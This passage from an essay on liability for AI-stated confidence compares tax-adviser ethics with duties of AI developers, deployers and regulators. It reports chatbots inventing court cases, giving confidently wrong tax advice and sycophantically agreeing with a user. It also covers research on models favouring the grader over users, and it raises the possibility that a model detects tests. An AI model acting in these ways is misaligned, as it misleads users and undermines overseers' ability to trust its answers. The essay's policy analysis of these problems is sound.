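Ventry and Borden contrast tax lawyers, who face serious sanctions, with lawyers whose ethics rules allow any argument that isn't frivolous and who can make predictions with little fear of discipline. If punishment improves accuracy, tax lawyers should make better predictions. But Ventry and Borden reason from how the rules work, and nobody appears to have compared the two groups' results.

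The closest evidence is discouraging, because the trial lawyers who forecast their own cases were overconfident even though their clients see them lose. The threat of a penalty may make a lawyer read the authorities more carefully, but he can learn which of his estimates are too high only from results, which tax advisers rarely get.

Some of the rules that Ventry and Borden credit with improving accuracy work by removing temptation. For example, they discourage fees set as a percentage of the tax saved, which would pay an adviser more for a favourable conclusion. They also forbid advisers to guarantee that a position will succeed.

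### What a penalty can do to a model

A model can't lose a licence or compensate a client. But developers can penalize it during training, which changes how it states confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a small model with a Brier penalty, and it became much better calibrated.

Training can shape a model's behaviour, as professional discipline shapes an adviser's, but it cannot compensate someone who relied on a bad answer. It also doesn't give users the usual reason to trust a confident speaker, which is that the speaker's reputation is at stake. Someone who reads "almost certain" from a model has to rely on the model's audited record or on whoever is accountable for it.

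### The professional who adopts the answer

Current law is clearest when a lawyer files work that an AI produced. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Tax courts have responded similarly. In Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), the tax practitioner Pramod Siva reports that the US Tax Court struck out a memorandum that relied on fabricated cases, and that a Minnesota court referred a lawyer to the disciplinary authorities over an AI-written brief. In another case, a lawyer relied on a nonexistent "safe harbor", a rule protecting taxpayers who meet certain conditions, so the taxpayer incurred an understatement penalty they could otherwise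 have avoided.

Siva argues that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to verify what they file. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task, so lawyers could perhaps take audited confidence levels into account. A lawyer might reasonably spend less time checking an "almost certain" answer if the tool had a good record on similar questions, but she would still be responsible for the result.

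These sanctions all concerned invented authorities, which an opposing lawyer can discover in minutes. An inflated confidence level is much harder to spot. Suppose a model rates a position "should" when the authorities support only "more likely than not", and Baker signs an opinion at the higher level. He is as responsible for the opinion as if he had worked without the model. Under the reasoning in *Williams v. Ely*, he could be negligent for overstating his confidence even if the conclusion was reasonable.

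This protects clients only if a professional is involved. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave users incorrect tax advice while confidently telling them, "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). Someone who believed this would file a return that no licensed adviser had seen. If the IRS then imposed a penalty, the taxpayer would probably struggle to show reasonable reliance on a competent adviser.

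### The business that offers the tool

A deployer is a business that builds a developer's model into its own product, such as a tax-preparation service. The deployer often decides which documents the model can search and how the product displays confidence levels, so it can prevent some errors that the developer cannot.

A small Canadian case shows how a deployer might be liable for a single answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation.

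The airline could have checked that answer against its own rules, but even a careful deployer will sometimes be wrong about an unsettled tax question. If a product labels an answer "very likely (75–90%)" and the answer proves wrong, the deployer can say that it disclosed the chance of error. A court would then need to know how often answers with that label are right, which it could not learn from one user's case.

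### The developer

The developer trains the model and has the most control over how it expresses confidence. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency with power over unfair or deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations.

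The demands run to more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The marketing documents could lead to questions about how reliable the companies say their models are, but nothing reported so far concerns the confidence of individual answers.

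State lawsuits come a little closer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could endanger the public.

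Florida's complaint deals most directly with reliability. The state objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, and it quotes chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Its legal claim is that OpenAI misrepresented the product's abilities, and it offers the wrong tax advice as evidence. It also cites a study in which about 45% of AI answers about the news contained errors. That figure measures accuracy, not whether the wrong answers sounded any less sure than the right ones.

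| Action | Main subject | Closest connection to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy | Claims about reliability in marketing |
| Florida lawsuit | Safety, reliability, children's data | Advertisements that omit the chance of error |
| Eight state lawsuits | Harm to children, deception of adults | Dangerous medical advice |
| California lawsuit | Safety claims, risks to the public | None reported |
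| Subpoena from 42 states | Advertising, user engagement, data, sycophancy | Answers that tell users what they want to hear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits of large developers | Auditors could in theory check calibration |

The 42-state subpoena of OpenAI may come closest to addressing individual answers. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena seeks information about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model might state a higher confidence level because the user hopes for one.

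Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Similar laws in California and New York focus on safety frameworks and serious incidents, so the Illinois auditors may never check how often answers an AI calls "likely" are right.

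A published scale could bring confidence levels under existing consumer law. Florida law treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. If a developer prints "75–90%" beside answers it knows are right only 60% of the time, the range would be a false claim about its product. A regulator could prove this with an audit instead of arguing about what "reliable" means in an advertisement.

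The same clarity might discourage companies from adopting a scale. Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation also counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Arkansas is seeking the same amount per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 mislabelled answers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Courts might well count differently, but a cautious company could still prefer to say "may well" because nobody can prove it false.

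Tax advisers accept the risk of stating a confidence level because their clients need particular phrases to avoid penalties or complete a deal. Large customers could create similar demand for confidence levels from AI by requiring them in their contracts.

### Paying clients and training rewards

A client who pays for a tax opinion usually wants a high confidence level. A model can face similar pressure during training if the person or program scoring its answers gives confident answers higher scores.

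In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined a related problem, whether models were trying to satisfy the grader or the user. These aims normally lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers trained models on invented documents which stated that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another.

The contrast was necessary because a model might otherwise assume that everyone agreed. A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain coding style, and then adopted it, might still be trying to help the user. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and later versions sided more with the grader.

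The experiment did not cover confidence levels, but it suggests that a model could learn to give whatever level it expects the grader to reward, even if a lower one would serve users better.

Pressure from a client affects one opinion at a time, and an adviser who notices it can refuse. A grader's preference can affect millions of answers without anyone intending it. But a developer can change what the grader rewards, while a law firm cannot stop its clients from hoping for good news. Replacing a reward for sounding sure with a Brier reward serves a similar purpose to discouraging fees that depend on the tax saved.

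Users can also push a model towards confidence. The Florida complaint describes Allan Brooks, who repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the mathematical theory they were developing together was real. ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was, but its repeated answers were not independent second opinions. A former OpenAI safety researcher later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges.

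### Defensive hedging

Making companies pay for confident errors could lead them to hedge everything. Tax practitioners did something similar when they added a standard disclaimer to every email, and lawyers writing to financial auditors usually avoid predicting the outcome of a lawsuit. Florida's complaint that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention mistakes could have the same result, since OpenAI could answer it with a general warning that doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

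A calibration audit discourages this because a level can fail for being too cautious as well as too confident. A liability rule with a suitable formula could do the same. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, and the company that offers it faces one of two rules. The first charges $100 for every wrong answer given with more than 50% confidence. The second charges $100 times the answer's Brier score.

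| Confidence the model states | Average charge for confident errors | Average Brier charge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $25.00 |
| 80% | $20 | $16.00 |
| 95% | $20 | $18.25 |

Under the first rule, the company pays least if the model always gives 50%. It also pays no more for 95% than for 80%, so the rule does not discourage exaggeration above the threshold. Under the Brier charge, the company pays least if the model gives the accurate figure.

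The company could avoid the Brier charge by refusing to answer. A $25 charge for each refusal would remove the incentive to refuse, since an accurately stated probability never costs more than $25 on average. But it would also penalize sensible refusals.

Ordinary lawsuits could not easily hold anyone responsible for an AI's overcautious answers, because courts compensate people for losses and these answers produce few claims. A company that took a bad deduction on a model's advice can use the IRS bill to show its loss. But if the company gave up a good deduction because the model called it "unlikely", it may never find out that the model was wrong. If it sued, it would have to prove that the deduction would have succeeded, even though no court had considered it.

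A contract could treat overconfidence and underconfidence more equally. For example, a developer could promise refunds if an audit found that clearly less than 75% or clearly more than 90% of "very likely" answers were correct. The refund could be larger for overconfidence if that did more harm. The contract would also need to set a minimum for how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones, or the developer could meet its terms by giving nearly every answer the same label.

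Alternatively, regulators could punish bad practice rather than individual mistakes. This is closer to tax law, in which a careful opinion can be wrong without any breach of duty. A developer would be liable if it kept using the label "very likely" after its records showed that the range was inaccurate, but not merely because one such answer was wrong, since 10–25% of them should be. To stop developers from avoiding liability by not checking, the law would have to require regular audits or hold them responsible for what an audit would have found.

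### What investigators can learn from a model

Some features of AI would make such rules easier to enforce than the rules for tax advisers. A law firm that has written a thousand opinions may have only a few dozen court decisions to check them against. If a model gave 10,000 "very likely" tax answers a month and specialists could check 5% of them, an auditor would have 660 checked answers in about six weeks, which is enough for a fairly sensitive test.

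The easiest answers to check, such as a filing deadline or a penalty rate, are often the easiest to get right. A good record on those would not prove that the model's confidence levels are accurate on unsettled law. Mistakes also do more harm when a model gives a large number of answers. Siva warns that controls designed for isolated errors will not be enough when AI repeats the same error at scale.

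Investigators can also ask a model the same question again. The Florida complaint describes two people who sent chatbots very similar accounts of brain haemorrhage symptoms. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Each saw only one answer, but repeating the question with small changes in wording could have revealed the disagreement.

In the Williams merger, no one could find out whether Latham would have given its "should" opinion if its client had still wanted the deal. An investigator could test an AI model for this by giving it the same documents 100 times, 50 for a client who wants the merger and 50 for a client who wants to get out of it. If the model wrote "should" 40 times for the first client and 10 times for the second, its confidence level would clearly depend on what the client wanted.

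This test could miss the problem if the model detected the test and behaved differently. It also requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and the documents it used, so a law holding companies responsible for confidence levels would have to make them keep all three.
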